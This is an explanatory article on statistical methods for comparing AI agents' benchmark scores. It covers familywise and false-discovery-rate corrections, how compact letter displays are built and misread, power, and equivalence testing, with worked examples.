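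The family should also include comparisons that the evaluator made but didn't highlight. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, ranks nine models and highlights the eight pairs that are adjacent in the ranking, but corrects for all 36 pairs. After this correction, three of the eight adjacent pairs do not differ significantly.

### Several metrics

Evaluators often score the same agents on several metrics, such as success rate, cost and speed, and print a letter display for each. Even if each display has a 5% familywise error rate, the chance of a false difference somewhere in the set can be higher. With five independent metrics and equal agents, it is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Metrics from the same runs are usually correlated, which may lower this chance. With five metrics, it can't exceed 25% whatever the correlation.

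To keep the overall rate at 5%, the evaluator can run each of the five Tukey-Kramer tests at the 1% level. With five agents and 120 degrees of freedom, this raises the cutoff from 2.77 to about 3.33 standard errors. All four significant pairs in the running example would stay significant, because they are at least 3.87 standard errors apart.

Whether the metrics form one family depends on the claim. If different readers will use the speed and accuracy results for separate decisions, separate 5% rates are defensible. If the evaluator plans to claim that A beats D "on at least one metric", all five displays belong to one family. The evaluator can also name a primary metric in advance. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026), a study of conversations among language-model agents, does something similar. It measures behaviour in the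 final paragraph of each reply and in the full reply, and corrects for multiple comparisons within each set of tests, but claims familywise control only for the final-paragraph results.

### The false discovery rate

With 41 agents there are 820 pairs, and the Tukey-Kramer cutoff is about 3.9 standard errors. Liu, Leung and Shao (2017), in *False Discovery Control for Pairwise Comparisons*, consider any familywise method too conservative to be useful at such sizes. The main alternative is to control the **false discovery rate**, the average share of declared differences that are false, counting a report with no declared differences as zero. This rate never exceeds the familywise error rate, and the two are equal when all the agents are equal. A procedure that controls only the false discovery rate can therefore declare more differences.

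The usual procedure, by Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the p-values of all m pairs from smallest to largest. It finds the last p-value that is no larger than 0.05 × i/m, where i is its position in the list, and counts that pair and all those before it as significant. For the five agents in the example, the sixth and seventh p-values (A–B and B–D) are both about 0.022, below their limits of 0.030 and 0.035. The eighth (A–C) is 0.0406, just above its limit of 0.0400. So the procedure separates seven pairs, compared with four for Tukey-Kramer and eight for unadjusted tests.

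Late in life Tukey came to favour this approach. According to Benjamini and Braun, he liked that the procedure is strict when few differences are clear, as in data mining, and lenient when most are. He also liked that it depends less on exactly how one defines the family. The US national school assessment, which compares many states and student groups, has used it since 1998 to gain statistical power, according to NCES's *The False Discovery Rate (FDR) Procedure*.

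One reply is that the mathematical guarantee is weaker, because the original proof assumed independent tests and pairs that share an agent are not independent. Liu and colleagues proved that the procedure works for pairwise comparisons in the limit, as both the number of agents and the number of runs grow, but this is little guide to a comparison of five agents with 30 runs. The limiting error rate in their proof also counts wrong directions as errors, and it falls from 5% when all agents are equal to 2.5% when no two are.

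*The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (2026) disproved a long-standing conjecture about correlated two-sided tests with an example in which the false discovery rate exceeds its nominal 1%. The excess is small. *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* (2026) puts the example's rate above 1.04%, and Sun (2026), in *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not*, calculates a limit of about 1.16%. The example also isn't a set of pairwise comparisons. *Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence* (2026) shows that a low enough nominal level always guarantees a small false discovery rate, so these results are a poor reason to reject the procedure.

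A better reason is that the false discovery rate is an average over many reports, and the share of false discoveries in the one report a reader has may differ from it. Sun simulated 10,000 tests with a typical correlation of 0.1. The share of discoveries that were false averaged about 9%, as intended, but its standard deviation was about 5 percentage points. This share may vary even more when comparing agents, because two comparisons that share an agent have a correlation of 0.5 in absolute value when run counts are equal.

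Adding a very weak agent can also change the procedure's results for other pairs. Suppose the evaluator adds agent F, with a mean of 20 over 30 runs and the same standard deviation as the others (these numbers are also invented). F differs significantly from all five other agents, so A–C moves from eighth place among 10 pairs to thirteenth among 15. Its limit rises to 0.043, its p-value is about 0.040, and A now differs significantly from C. Under Tukey-Kramer, adding F would have made every other pair harder to separate.

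The gain in power is also uncertain when there are few agents. Keselman and colleagues note that earlier studies had compared the method only with Bonferroni-type procedures, and that other stepwise familywise methods might do as well. They consider it best suited to exploratory research, where a few errors are tolerable. An evaluator who screens hundreds of configurations and will rerun the promising ones can accept that some of the declared differences are false. But readers of a published display of five or ten agents will quote single pairs, and a limit on the average share of errors gives them little assurance about any one pair.

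## How do the letters encode the pairwise results?

In a letter display, two agents share at least one letter exactly when the difference between them is not significant. In the running example, A has the letter a, B has ab, C has abc, D has b and E has c. The difference between B and D is therefore not significant, because they share b, but the difference between A and D is.

"Exactly" here means that two agents that differ significantly share no letter, and two that do not differ significantly share at least one. Giving C only the letter a would meet the first requirement but not the second, because it would wrongly show C as significantly different from D and E. C needs three letters because the test could not separate it from A, D or E, and those three all differ significantly from one another, so they can't share a letter. The number of letters should therefore not be read as a score,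 or abc as a grade between a and c.

### From underlines to letters

Older textbooks on experimental design used lines instead of letters. They listed the means in order and drew a line under each stretch of means whose two ends did not differ significantly. For the four agents with 30 runs each, the result looks like this:

```
A     B     D     E
72    66    60    50
--------
      --------
```

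Two agents differ significantly if no line runs under both. For example, A and D differ, even though each shares a line with B. The method works here because every pair has the same threshold. If the agents at the two ends of a stretch are closer together than the threshold, so is every pair inside it, and one line can cover them all.

The line method fails here because agent C has only 5 runs. The test does not separate C from E, so they need a common line. But D ranks between them, and a line from C to E would also join D and E, which differ significantly.

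Reordering the agents doesn't help. C must share a line with each of A, D and E. Wherever C is in the row, at least two of those three are on the same side of it. The line from C to the farther one also runs under the nearer one, so it joins two agents that differ significantly.

emmeans' *Re-engineering CLDs*, part of the documentation for an R package that compares estimated means, explains the failure in general terms. When standard errors are unequal, two neighbouring means can differ significantly while two more distant ones do not, and a continuous line can't skip the mean in the middle. A letter can. Piepho (2004), in *An Algorithm for a Letter-Based Representation of All-Pairwise Comparisons*, gave a general method for assigning letters to any complete set of pairwise p-values, whatever test produced them. In a balanced analysis of variance, where all the groups have the same size,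 it reproduces the familiar lines.

### Letters as cliques

The problem is easier to see as a graph, in which each agent is a point and an edge joins every pair that does not differ significantly. The example has six such pairs:

```
A-------B
 \     / \
  \   /   \
   \ /     \
    C-------D
    |
    E
```

Agents can share a letter only if an edge joins every pair of them. Graph theorists call such a set a **clique**. A, B and C form a clique, and so do B, C and D. C, D and E do not, because no edge joins D and E.

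Any two agents joined by an edge must also share a letter. The groups of agents that share a letter therefore form an **edge clique cover**, which *A Framework for Computing Greedy Clique Cover* (Ullah, 2021) defines as a set of cliques that together contain every edge of the graph. *Algorithms for Compact Letter Displays* (Gramm, Guo and colleagues, 2007) uses this equivalence to apply results from computer science to letter displays. An agent that differs significantly from all the others has no edges, and by convention it gets its own letter.

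A valid display always exists, because each edge can have its own letter. In the example, that would take six letters and label the agents ab, acd, bcef, de and f. The display with a, ab, abc, b and c shows the same pairwise results and is preferable only because it is shorter.

### Insert and absorb

Piepho's algorithm starts with all the agents in a single column, as if no two differed. Each column that remains at the end becomes a letter. The algorithm takes the significant pairs one at a time. In the "insert" step, it replaces any column that contains both agents of the pair with two copies, and removes a different agent of the pair from each copy. If one column now lies entirely inside another, the "absorb" step deletes the smaller column because it is redundant.

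| Significant pair | Column to split | Columns after splitting | Columns after absorbing |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | ABCDE | ABCDE |
| A–D | ABCDE | ABCE, BCDE | ABCE, BCDE |
| A–E | ABCE | ABC, BCE, BCDE | ABC, BCDE |
| B–E | BCDE | ABC, BCD, CDE | ABC, BCD, CDE |
| D–E | CDE | ABC, BCD, CD, CE | ABC, BCD, CE |

In the third row, splitting ABCE produces ABC and BCE. The algorithm deletes BCE because BCDE contains it. In the last row, it deletes CD because BCD contains it.

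The final columns are lettered a (A, B and C), b (B, C and D) and c (C and E). Each agent's label in the running example combines the letters of the columns that include it.

Processing the pairs in a different order would produce the same three columns. After each step, the columns are the largest possible groups that contain none of the significant pairs processed so far. After the last step, they are the cliques to which no other agent can be added, and these depend only on the graph.

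Three is also the smallest number of letters that works here. The pairs A–B, B–D and C–E each need a letter, and no two of these pairs can share one. For example, a letter covering both A–B and B–D would wrongly join A to D.

### Letters that skip an agent

The letter c appears beside C and E but not beside D, whose mean lies between theirs. Agents that share a letter therefore don't always form an unbroken band of scores. This happens here because the test requires a gap of 13.4 points to separate C from another agent but only 7.15 to separate D from E.

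emmeans illustrates the same effect with simulated data. Its seven treatments have labels A to G, which have nothing to do with the five agents here, and it uses numbers in place of letters. The individual observations have a standard deviation of 1.

| Treatment | True mean | Observations | Estimated mean | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 15 | 15 | 14.6 | 1 |
| E | 15 | 29 | 15.0 | 1 |
| D | 15 | 18 | 15.3 | 1 |
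| G | 16 | 14 | 15.3 | 1 |
| A | 16 | 19 | 16.4 | 2 |
| F | 17 | 2 | 16.6 | 12 |
| C | 19 | 16 | 19.3 | 3 |

Four treatments with low means share symbol 1. Treatment F also has it, but treatment A does not, even though F's estimated mean is higher than A's. F has only two observations, so its standard error is 0.67, about three times A's. The test therefore finds a significant difference between A and G but not between F and G.

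Because the data are simulated, the display can be checked against the true means. Treatments A and G both have a true mean of 16, so the significant difference between them is a false positive. Treatment F has a higher true mean than the four treatments that share symbol 1 with it, but the test detected none of these differences. An imprecisely estimated mean tends to get more symbols because the test can distinguish it from fewer of the other means.

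emmeans calls a gap like this "almost a gift" because it makes readers think about what the groups mean. (Russell Lenth, who wrote the package, objects to letter displays because readers take a shared letter as a sign of equality, and the package offers "equivalence sets" as an alternative.)

SAS describes a more extreme case. Four cells, again labelled A to D, have means in the order A > B > C > D, with two observations each in A and D and 10,000 each in B and C. The difference between B and C might then be significant while the much larger difference between A and D is not. The standard error of the A–D difference is about 71 times that of the B–C difference, so A and D could be 70 times as far apart as B and C and still be less clearly separated. If B–C is the only significant pair, the letters from top to bottom are ab, a, b, ab, so the highest and lowest means share both letters while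 the two middle means share none.

### Using as few letters as possible

A display with fewer letters is easier to read, but finding the smallest possible number is difficult. Gramm and colleagues point out that the problem is the same as finding the smallest edge clique cover, which is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time bounded by a fixed power of the number of agents. They also cite a 1966 proof that n agents never need more than n²/4 letters, which allows up to 6 letters for five agents and 100 for twenty.

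The difficulty arises only when standard errors differ between pairs. If all pairs have the same threshold, the old underlines already use the fewest possible letters, apart from those for agents that stand alone. The two agents at the ends of a line have no other line in common, so removing any line would falsely separate them.

With unequal standard errors, insert-and-absorb can produce far more letters than necessary. Suppose ten agents form five pairs, and the only significant differences are between the two members of each pair. Each significant difference doubles the number of letters, so the algorithm ends with 2⁵ = 32 letters when six would be enough.

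Gramm and colleagues compared insert-and-absorb with two other algorithms on data from crop trials. Clique-growing works in the opposite direction from insert-and-absorb. It starts as if all the treatments differed and adds the non-significant pairs one at a time. Its running time grows at most with the cube of the number of treatments, but it may use more letters than necessary. The search-tree algorithm shrinks the problem, then tries every way of covering each remaining pair. It always finds the smallest number of letters, but its running time can grow exponentially.

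| Trial | Treatments | Non-significant pairs | Insert-and-absorb | Clique-growing | Search-tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triticale | 17 | 86 | 5 letters | 5 letters | 5 letters |
| Rapeseed | 74 | 1,758 | 29 letters, 0.15 s | 27 letters, 0.03 s | 25 letters, 0.35 s |
| Wheat | 124 | 4,847 | 56 letters, 1.93 s | 50 letters, 0.20 s | 49 letters, 4.00 s |

Even on the wheat data, the exact answer took four seconds on a 2007 computer. For the 17 triticale varieties, which are closer in number to most agent comparisons, all three algorithms produced displays with five letters. The choice of algorithm matters mainly for displays that are too crowded to read. Piepho limited his software to 26 letters because, in his experience, displays that need many letters become messy and hardly ever make sense.

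Piepho's algorithm has an optional final step, called **sweeping**, that makes the display cleaner by removing a letter from an agent when other letters already cover all the pairs it represents. aigorahub's *cld-reducer*, a Python package that searches for the smallest total number of letters, gives an example with five samples usually labeled A, AB, ABC, BC and C. Sample 3 can lose its B because it still shares A with sample 2 and C with sample 4. On wheat data from Piepho's article, with 20 treatments, the package reduces the total from 56 letters to 44, using four different letters.

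Gramm and colleagues had left open whether a display with the fewest printed letters might need more columns than the minimum. Ennis, Fayle and Ennis (2012) report in *Assignment-minimum clique coverings* that minimizing the number of printed letters is NP-hard, as is minimizing the number of columns. According to aigorahub, they also found graphs for which no single display minimizes both.

Reducing the letters makes gaps harder to interpret. In the five-sample example, B now joins samples 2 and 4 but skips sample 3, which does not differ significantly from either. In the running example, c skips D because D and E differ significantly. The two gaps look alike, so a skipped agent is not proof of a significant difference, and readers have to compare the full labels.

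### How software packages differ

Sweeping is one of the steps that vary between packages. *cld.R*, the source code for letter displays in the R package multcomp, sweeps twice. The manual for another R package, *multcompView* (Graves, Piepho and Selzer, 2026), states that the package does not sweep. Both kinds of display contain the same pairwise results. For the five agents here, the labels would also be the same, because every letter is necessary.

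Other differences between packages do affect the labels. The table shows four displays of the example data.

| Procedure | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tukey-Kramer | a | ab | abc | b | c |
| Tukey-Kramer in scikit-posthocs, agents listed from E to A | c | bc | abc | b | a |
| Tukey's test with one average run count (SAS, MEANS with LINES) | a | ab | ab | bc | c |
| Unadjusted p-values (default in Piepho's SAS macro) | a | b | bc | c | d |

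The labels from the Python package scikit-posthocs contain the same ten pairwise results as the ordinary Tukey-Kramer display. Its *compact_letter_display* function assigns letters in the order the user lists the agents, so the best agent gets c if it is listed last. emmeans gives its first symbol to the lowest mean, while Piepho's macro gives the letter a to the highest. A reader who assumes that a marks the best agent can therefore reverse the ranking, even when the display is correct.

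The third row of the table has two wrong results. SAS's *MEANS Statement* can draw lines for unequal groups, but it replaces the run counts with their harmonic mean. In the example this is 15 runs, which gives every pair a threshold of about 10.1 points. C and E then differ significantly and D and E do not, the reverse of the Tukey-Kramer results. No letter skips an agent, so the display also looks tidier. SAS's documentation warns that this can produce too many false positives when the counts are very different. It advises users to print confidence intervals instead, which SAS does by default for unequal groups.

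Another SAS command, the *LSMEANS Statement*, avoids this problem. It keeps a separate standard error for each pair. The lines it draws may hide significant differences between some pairs, but it lists those pairs separately. For example, a line from C to E would hide the difference between D and E, so a reader would have to look for that pair in the list.

The last row shows how the wrong input can pass unnoticed. Piepho's macro reads p-values from a table produced by SAS. Unless the user names another column, it uses the p-values from ordinary t-tests, even if the table also contains Tukey-adjusted ones. The labels then show the results of unadjusted tests without indicating that they are unadjusted.

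Software can also print the wrong letters. In *Letters report vs differences report. Are they different?*, Cristian posted JMP 13.0 results in which the letters contradicted the p-values. The experiment compared three kinds of lighting, each with and without a chemical. The standard error was 0.93 for comparisons within one kind of lighting and 5.02 for all others. Only the three comparisons within a kind of lighting were significant, but JMP printed no common letter for two other pairs, whose p-values were 0.76 and 0.9999. A JMP expert replied that this was a known bug, fixed in version 13.2, and that nobody should use the letters from 13.0.

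A correct display for that experiment needs four letters:

| Lighting | Without the chemical | With the chemical |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | ab | cd |
| B6 | ac | bd |
| Control | ad | bc |

Labels in the same row share no letters, and any two labels from different rows share exactly one. The display is correct, but few readers would see at a glance that it contains three significant differences. A sentence naming the three pairs would be clearer.

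*Help with Reading a Connecting Letters Report* describes a milder fault in an add-in, found by another JMP user, ataylor. One column joined groups 3, 4 and 5, while the next joined groups 0, 1, 3, 4 and 5. The absorb step should have deleted the smaller column. The extra column doesn't change any pairwise result, but readers may think that groups 3, 4 and 5 have something special in common.

Packages also differ in what they do when letters run out. Piepho's macro prints no display if it needs more than 26. scikit-posthocs uses both lower-case and upper-case letters and stops with an error after 52, while SAS's MEANS command stops if a mean belongs to more than 24 groups. multcompView continues with labels such as ".a". Its manual applies the method to 43 judges, joining those with similar ratings, and describes the result as "compact but undecipherable".

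An evaluator can catch most of these errors by checking the letters against the pairwise p-values. Each pair that shares a letter should have an adjusted p-value above 0.05. The check takes a few lines of code and works with any package.

### What the letters leave out

The letters preserve all ten yes-or-no results but nothing else about the comparisons. A and E are 22 points apart and D and E are 10 points apart, but neither pair shares a letter, so the letters don't distinguish the larger gap from the smaller one. Dividing every score by 100 would leave the letters unchanged, so they can't show whether a lead is large enough to matter. Without the column of means, they also don't show which of two agents scored higher.

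The letters also don't show how large each p-value is. C shares one letter with D and another with E, so the display marks both pairs the same way, even though the Tukey-Kramer p-value is about 0.99 for C and D and about 0.10 for C and E.

Connecting letters lose the most information about results close to the significance threshold. SAS Communities' *Interpreting the Lines or Connecting Letters Report* (2025) gives an example with three groups of three observations, with means of 50, 60 and 70 and labels A, AB and B. The simultaneous interval for the difference between the groups with means of 50 and 60 runs from −20.021 to 0.021. Their shared letter doesn't show that the 10-point gap fell short of significance by only about 0.02, or that the true difference could plausibly be twice as large as the observed one.

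The letters also omit run counts. C has the label abc and 5 runs, but an agent with 500 runs could have the same label if its mean were close enough to the others. C needs more runs before anyone can say much about it, while the agent with 500 runs has already been measured precisely. The evaluator can show this difference by printing each agent's run count and standard error beside its letters.

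The intervals need more space because each belongs to a pair of agents rather than a single agent. JMP's *All Pairwise Comparisons* (2024) describes a separate report with the difference, standard error, p-value and interval for each pair. JMP also plots each interval as a line segment on a chart with a diagonal that represents equal means. If a segment crosses the diagonal, the pair does not differ significantly. A shorter segment means the runs measured the difference more precisely. The segment for C and E would be long and would only just cross the diagonal.

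## Does a shared letter mean that two agents perform equally well?

No, a shared letter means only that the test has not found a difference between the two agents. They may perform alike, or there may have been too few runs to tell. In the example, C and D share the letter b, and their averages are 2 points apart. But the simultaneous interval for C minus D runs from −11.4 to 15.4, so C could be anywhere from 11 points worse than D to 15 points better.

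Treating a shared letter as proof of equal performance would also lead to a contradiction. B shares one letter with A and another with D, so all three agents would have to be equal, but A and D differ significantly in the test.

Agent C shares a letter with every other agent because it has only 5 runs. If it had 30 runs and the same average of 62, it would lose two of its three letters. The labels would then be a for A, ab for B, b for both C and D, and c for E.

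### What the test can miss

With 30 runs each, two agents differ significantly if their averages are at least 7.15 points apart. If their true gap is exactly 7.15, the observed gap is as likely to fall below the threshold as above it, so the test detects the difference only about half the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the usual target for power, the true gap has to exceed the threshold by 0.84 standard errors, which makes it about 9.3 points (7.15 + 0.84 × 2.58). For a pair that includes C, the true gap has to be about 17.4 points.

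The table gives the chance that the Tukey-Kramer test will detect a true gap between one particular pair of agents, assuming a known standard deviation of 10.

| True gap, in points | Both agents have 30 runs | One agent is C |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 4% |
| 10 | 87% | 24% |
| 15 | over 99% | 63% |
| 20 | over 99% | 91% |

Two agents with 30 runs each and a true difference of 5 points will share a letter in about four out of five evaluations. If one of them has only 5 runs, they will nearly always share a letter.

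An evaluator can work out in advance how many runs a given gap requires. For agents with equal run counts, the number of runs per agent is approximately

n = 2s²(c + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the smallest gap worth finding and c is the test's cutoff in standard errors of a difference. The cutoff rises with the number of agents, so the runs needed per agent rise too. For a 5-point gap and a standard deviation of 10:

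| Agents in the report | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs per agent for 80% power | 63 | 102 | 129 | 154 |
| Total runs | 126 | 510 | 1,290 | 3,080 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many runs. With five agents, it would take about 408 runs per agent for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2.5-point gap.

### Why power calculated from the result doesn't help

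Some researchers calculate power only after a test is non-significant, treating the observed gap as the true one. If this "observed power" is high, they reason, the test would probably have found a real difference, so the two groups must be nearly equal. Hoenig and Heisey (2001) show in *The Abuse of Power* that this reasoning fails. They found articles in 19 applied journals that recommend power calculations of this general kind after an experiment.

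For a simple one-sided test, observed power is

1 − Φ(z_α − z_p)

where z_p is the observed difference in standard errors, z_α is the cutoff and Φ is again the area under the bell curve. The p-value already determines z_p, so observed power is only the p-value on another scale. A result exactly at the cutoff has an observed power of 50%, and a non-significant result has less. Nobody can therefore obtain the combination that the argument needs, a non-significant result with high observed power.

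The same calculation for the Tukey-Kramer test shows how misleading the reasoning can be:

| Pair | Observed gap | Gap in standard errors | Observed power |
|---|---|---|---|
| C–D | 2 | 0.41 | 1% |
| A–B | 6 | 2.32 | 33% |
| C–E | 12 | 2.48 | 39% |

C and E have the highest observed power of any pair that shares a letter. By this reasoning, the evidence for equal performance would be strongest for C and E, even though they are 12 points apart and closer to a significant difference than any other such pair. Hoenig and Heisey call this the "power approach paradox".

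The gap that a test was likely to find also can't serve as an upper limit on the true gap. For A and B, the test had 80% power to find a gap of 9.3 points and did not find a significant difference, but the simultaneous interval for A minus B extends to 13.2. It includes 12 points, even though the test would find a true gap of that size about 97% of the time. The power calculation ignores A's observed lead of 6 points, which makes a large true lead more plausible than an observed lead of zero would.

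Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) objects to treating every power calculation made after data collection as suspect when researchers routinely praise those made beforehand. The objection is fair for planning. The run counts in the table above don't depend on when they were calculated, because they start from a 5-point gap chosen for its importance. They describe what an evaluation of a given size can detect, which helps in planning the next one. For interpreting scores already collected, the interval is better because it shows which differences the data have not ruled out.

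### Two published comparisons of agents

In the simulated comparison of four agent designs discussed earlier, AlShikh and colleagues report that four pairs differ significantly. The significance threshold of about 8.5 percentage points is 4.05 × √(22.23/5). Here 22.23 is the published error variance and 5 is the number of domain averages (healthcare, law and so on) for each design, although each design attempted 750 simulated tasks.

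Treating each task as a separate observation gives a much lower threshold, about 4.9 points. The choice changes the result for two of the four pairs:

| Pair | Gap, in points | Published p-value | Significant with 20 domain averages? | Significant with 3,000 tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid – ReAct | 9.5 | < 0.001 | yes | yes |
| Hybrid – Chain-of-Thought | 7.1 | < 0.01 | no | yes |
| Tool-Augmented – ReAct | 5.7 | < 0.05 | no | yes |
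| Hybrid – Tool-Augmented | 3.7 | < 0.05 | no | no |

The published variance table also doesn't match the paper's own domain scores. Recalculating from those scores gives an F statistic of about 2.8, which is below the 5% critical value of 3.24, instead of the published 18.73. The published sum of squares between designs is about five times too large. With the recalculated error variance, the threshold rises to about 9.8 points and no pair differs significantly.

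All four designs would then share a letter, but that would not show that they perform equally well. Counting the same simulated tasks individually separates three pairs of designs, and an analysis that accounted for the domains the designs share would have yet another threshold.

Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026), in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, tested Claude Opus 4.6 with web search, OpenAI's o3-deep-research and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same 42 consulting tasks. A response was acceptable if it averaged at least 2.5 out of 3 on an expert's rubric, with no zeros, and passed at least 80% of the factual checks. Claude and o3 each produced 4 acceptable responses (9.5%) and Gemini produced 9 (21.4%).

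The paper compares each pair of agents with a paired test that uses only the tasks on which exactly one of them succeeded. A later section explains this kind of test.

| Pair | Only the first succeeded | Only the second succeeded | Both succeeded | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude – o3 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Claude – Gemini | 4 | 9 | 0 | 0.267 |
| o3 – Gemini | 1 | 6 | 3 | 0.125 |

None of the differences is significant. These tasks split evenly only between Claude and o3, not for every pair as the paper says. For Gemini minus Claude, a rough 95% interval runs from −4.5 to 28.3 percentage points, so Gemini's acceptance rate could be slightly lower than Claude's or far higher. If the observed pattern were the true one, detecting this difference with 80% power would take about 170 tasks, and more after correcting for the three comparisons. Asthana and colleagues plan a second release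 with roughly twice as many tasks, which would still be too few.

A letter display of acceptance rates would give Claude and o3 a shared letter, since their rates are identical (p = 1), but it would not show how their performance differs. They succeeded on entirely different tasks. On the paper's combined score, which runs from 0 to 100, o3 averaged 62.6 and Claude 42.0. A third of Claude's responses received a zero on at least one part of the rubric, compared with 5% of o3's.

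### Are the letters at fault, or their readers?

Researchers can define the letters correctly and still read a shared letter as equality. In *Computational Intelligence based Land-use Allocation Approaches for Mixed Use Areas*, Aosaf, Nayeem and colleagues (2025) compare optimization algorithms on a planning problem in Dhaka. They explain that algorithms with a common letter are not significantly different, but in the next paragraph they write that the letters allow "easy identification of statistically equivalent groups".

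The study ran each algorithm only five times because a run took four to five hours. It compared the algorithms using Dunn's test, which is based on average ranks, with a Bonferroni correction. With so few runs, this test can miss very large differences. Suppose there were five algorithms with five runs each, and every run of each algorithm beat every run of the next-best one. Neighbouring algorithms would then differ by 5 in average rank, but the test requires a difference of about 13.1. The best algorithm would therefore share a letter with the second and the third, however far apart their scores were.

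Lenth blames the display when readers conclude that agents sharing a letter perform equally well. According to the emmeans documentation, readers take a visible mark such as a letter for a finding, but a shared letter in a standard display marks a pair for which the test found no significant difference. *Compact letter displays*, the help page for the emmeans function that prints them, calls such displays misleading.

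Piepho considers letter displays sound as long as the caption explains them properly. In *A5. Compact Letter Display (CLD)*, a chapter of an online statistics course, Schmidt gives the caption that Piepho recommended in 2018: "Means not sharing any letter are significantly different at the chosen significance level." Schmidt advises against writing that means with the same letter "are equal" or "do not differ", since the test shows neither.

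Schmidt illustrates the problem with the weights of plants grown under two treatments and a control. Each group has 10 plants.

| Comparison | Difference in mean weight | Simultaneous 95% interval | Share a letter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control − treatment 1 | 0.37 | −0.32 to 1.06 | yes |
| Treatment 2 − control | 0.49 | −0.20 to 1.19 | yes |
| Treatment 2 − treatment 1 | 0.87 | 0.17 to 1.56 | no |

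The control shares a letter with both treatments, but the true difference between treatment 2 and the control could be as large as 1.19. That is more than the observed difference between the two treatments, which the test did separate.

Lenth and Piepho agree on what the letters mean but disagree about whether readers will interpret them correctly. The Dhaka paper supports Lenth, because researchers who knew the definition still wrote "equivalent". Piepho's caption is accurate, but it describes only the pairs without a common letter and leaves readers to guess about the rest. The note that emmeans prints under its displays covers those remaining pairs, warning that means with a common symbol have not been shown to be the same. A caption could include both statements by adding one line.

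According to Schmidt, Lenth also objects that letter displays omit p-values and the sizes of differences, which no caption can restore. Schmidt still finds the displays useful for up to about ten groups when readers know the format, but recommends intervals when the size of a difference matters more than whether it is significant.

emmeans can also reverse the rule, so that two means share a symbol only if they differ significantly. It calls the resulting groups "significance sets". In the running example, A, D and E all differ from one another, and so do B and E:

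| Agent | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard letters | a | ab | abc | b | c |
| Significance sets | a | b | c | a | ab |

C now shares no letter with any other agent, because the test has not shown that it differs from any of them. A shared letter in this display means that the test found a difference, but readers used to the standard display would need a clear warning about the change.

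### How to show that two agents are nearly equal

An evaluator can use **equivalence testing** to show that any difference between two agents' true means is too small to matter, though no number of runs can prove that the means are exactly equal. The evaluator first sets an equivalence margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice to whoever uses the results. For example, if a buyer would switch to a cheaper agent as long as it scored less than 5 points lower, the margin could be 5 points.

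The evaluator has to choose the margin before seeing the scores, because almost any pair will pass if the margin is wide enough. The test's null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least as large as the margin, in either direction, rather than the usual hypothesis of zero difference. The evaluator can call the two agents equivalent within that margin only if the data are strong enough to reject this null hypothesis.

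The standard method, known as TOST, uses two one-sided tests. The first tests whether the true difference is above −5, and the second tests whether it is below 5. The agents count as equivalent only if both tests are significant at the 5% level. Hoenig and Heisey credit Schuirmann (1987) with showing that this amounts to checking whether the 90% interval lies entirely between −5 and 5. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each of the two tests leaves 5% in one tail.

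Neither B–D nor C–D passes, even without a correction for multiple comparisons:

| Pair | Observed gap | Unadjusted 90% interval | Above −5? | Below 5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B–D | 6 | 1.7 to 10.3 | yes | no |
| C–D | 2 | −6.0 to 10.0 | no | no |

B and D could not pass because their observed gap exceeded the margin. C and D are close enough on average, but their interval is 16 points wide and the range between the margins is only 10, so they would have failed even with identical averages. With 5 runs, C can't pass this test against any agent that has 30 runs.

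Showing equivalence usually takes many runs. If two agents are equal and have 30 runs each, they will pass an equivalence test with a 5-point margin only about 22% of the time. Raising this to 80% takes about 69 runs per agent, or about 138 if the true gap is 2 points.

These numbers also show why a non-significant difference is a poor substitute for an equivalence test. As runs accumulate, the threshold for significance shrinks, so two agents need closer averages to keep sharing a letter. Hoenig and Heisey point out that this is backwards, since more precise data should make near-equality easier to show. With 300 runs each, two agents whose averages were 3 points apart would differ significantly but still pass the equivalence test with a 5-point margin.

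### Testing many pairs for equivalence

An evaluator who tests every pair for equivalence has more chances to make a false claim, just as with tests for differences. The emmeans documentation describes leaving equivalence tests unadjusted as typical. Unadjusted tests are adequate for a single pair chosen in advance, and also for a claim about a whole group chosen in advance, such as that B, C and D are all within 5 points of one another. The group claim requires every pair to pass. If the claim is false, at least one pair truly differs by 5 points or more, and that pair has at most a 5% chance of passing.

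Searching all the pairs for any that pass requires more caution, because one false pass is enough to produce a false claim. One safe method is to call two agents equivalent only if their simultaneous 95% interval lies inside the margin. In 95% of evaluations, every such interval contains the true difference, so at most 5% of reports will contain a false claim of equivalence. But for agents with 30 runs, these intervals extend 7.15 points on each side of the observed gap, so no pair in the example could pass with a 5-point margin. With equal counts, each of the five agents would need more than 60 runs before any pair could pass.

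The simulated data from emmeans show what can happen without this protection. The seven treatments are again labelled A to G, and the margin is 1.0. Unadjusted tests produce these equivalence sets, in which a common symbol means that two treatments passed the equivalence test:

| Treatment | True mean | Estimated mean | Standard symbols | Equivalence sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 15 | 14.6 | 1 | 1 |
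| E | 15 | 15.0 | 1 | 12 |
| D | 15 | 15.3 | 1 | 2 |
| G | 16 | 15.3 | 1 | 2 |
| A | 16 | 16.4 | 2 | 3 |
| F | 17 | 16.6 | 12 | 4 |
| C | 19 | 19.3 | 3 | 5 |

The new display corrects the most misleading part of the standard one. Treatment F, which has only two observations, shared a symbol with five other treatments in the standard display but shares none in the new one. Treatments B, E, D and G all had the symbol 1 in the standard display and now form two overlapping sets.

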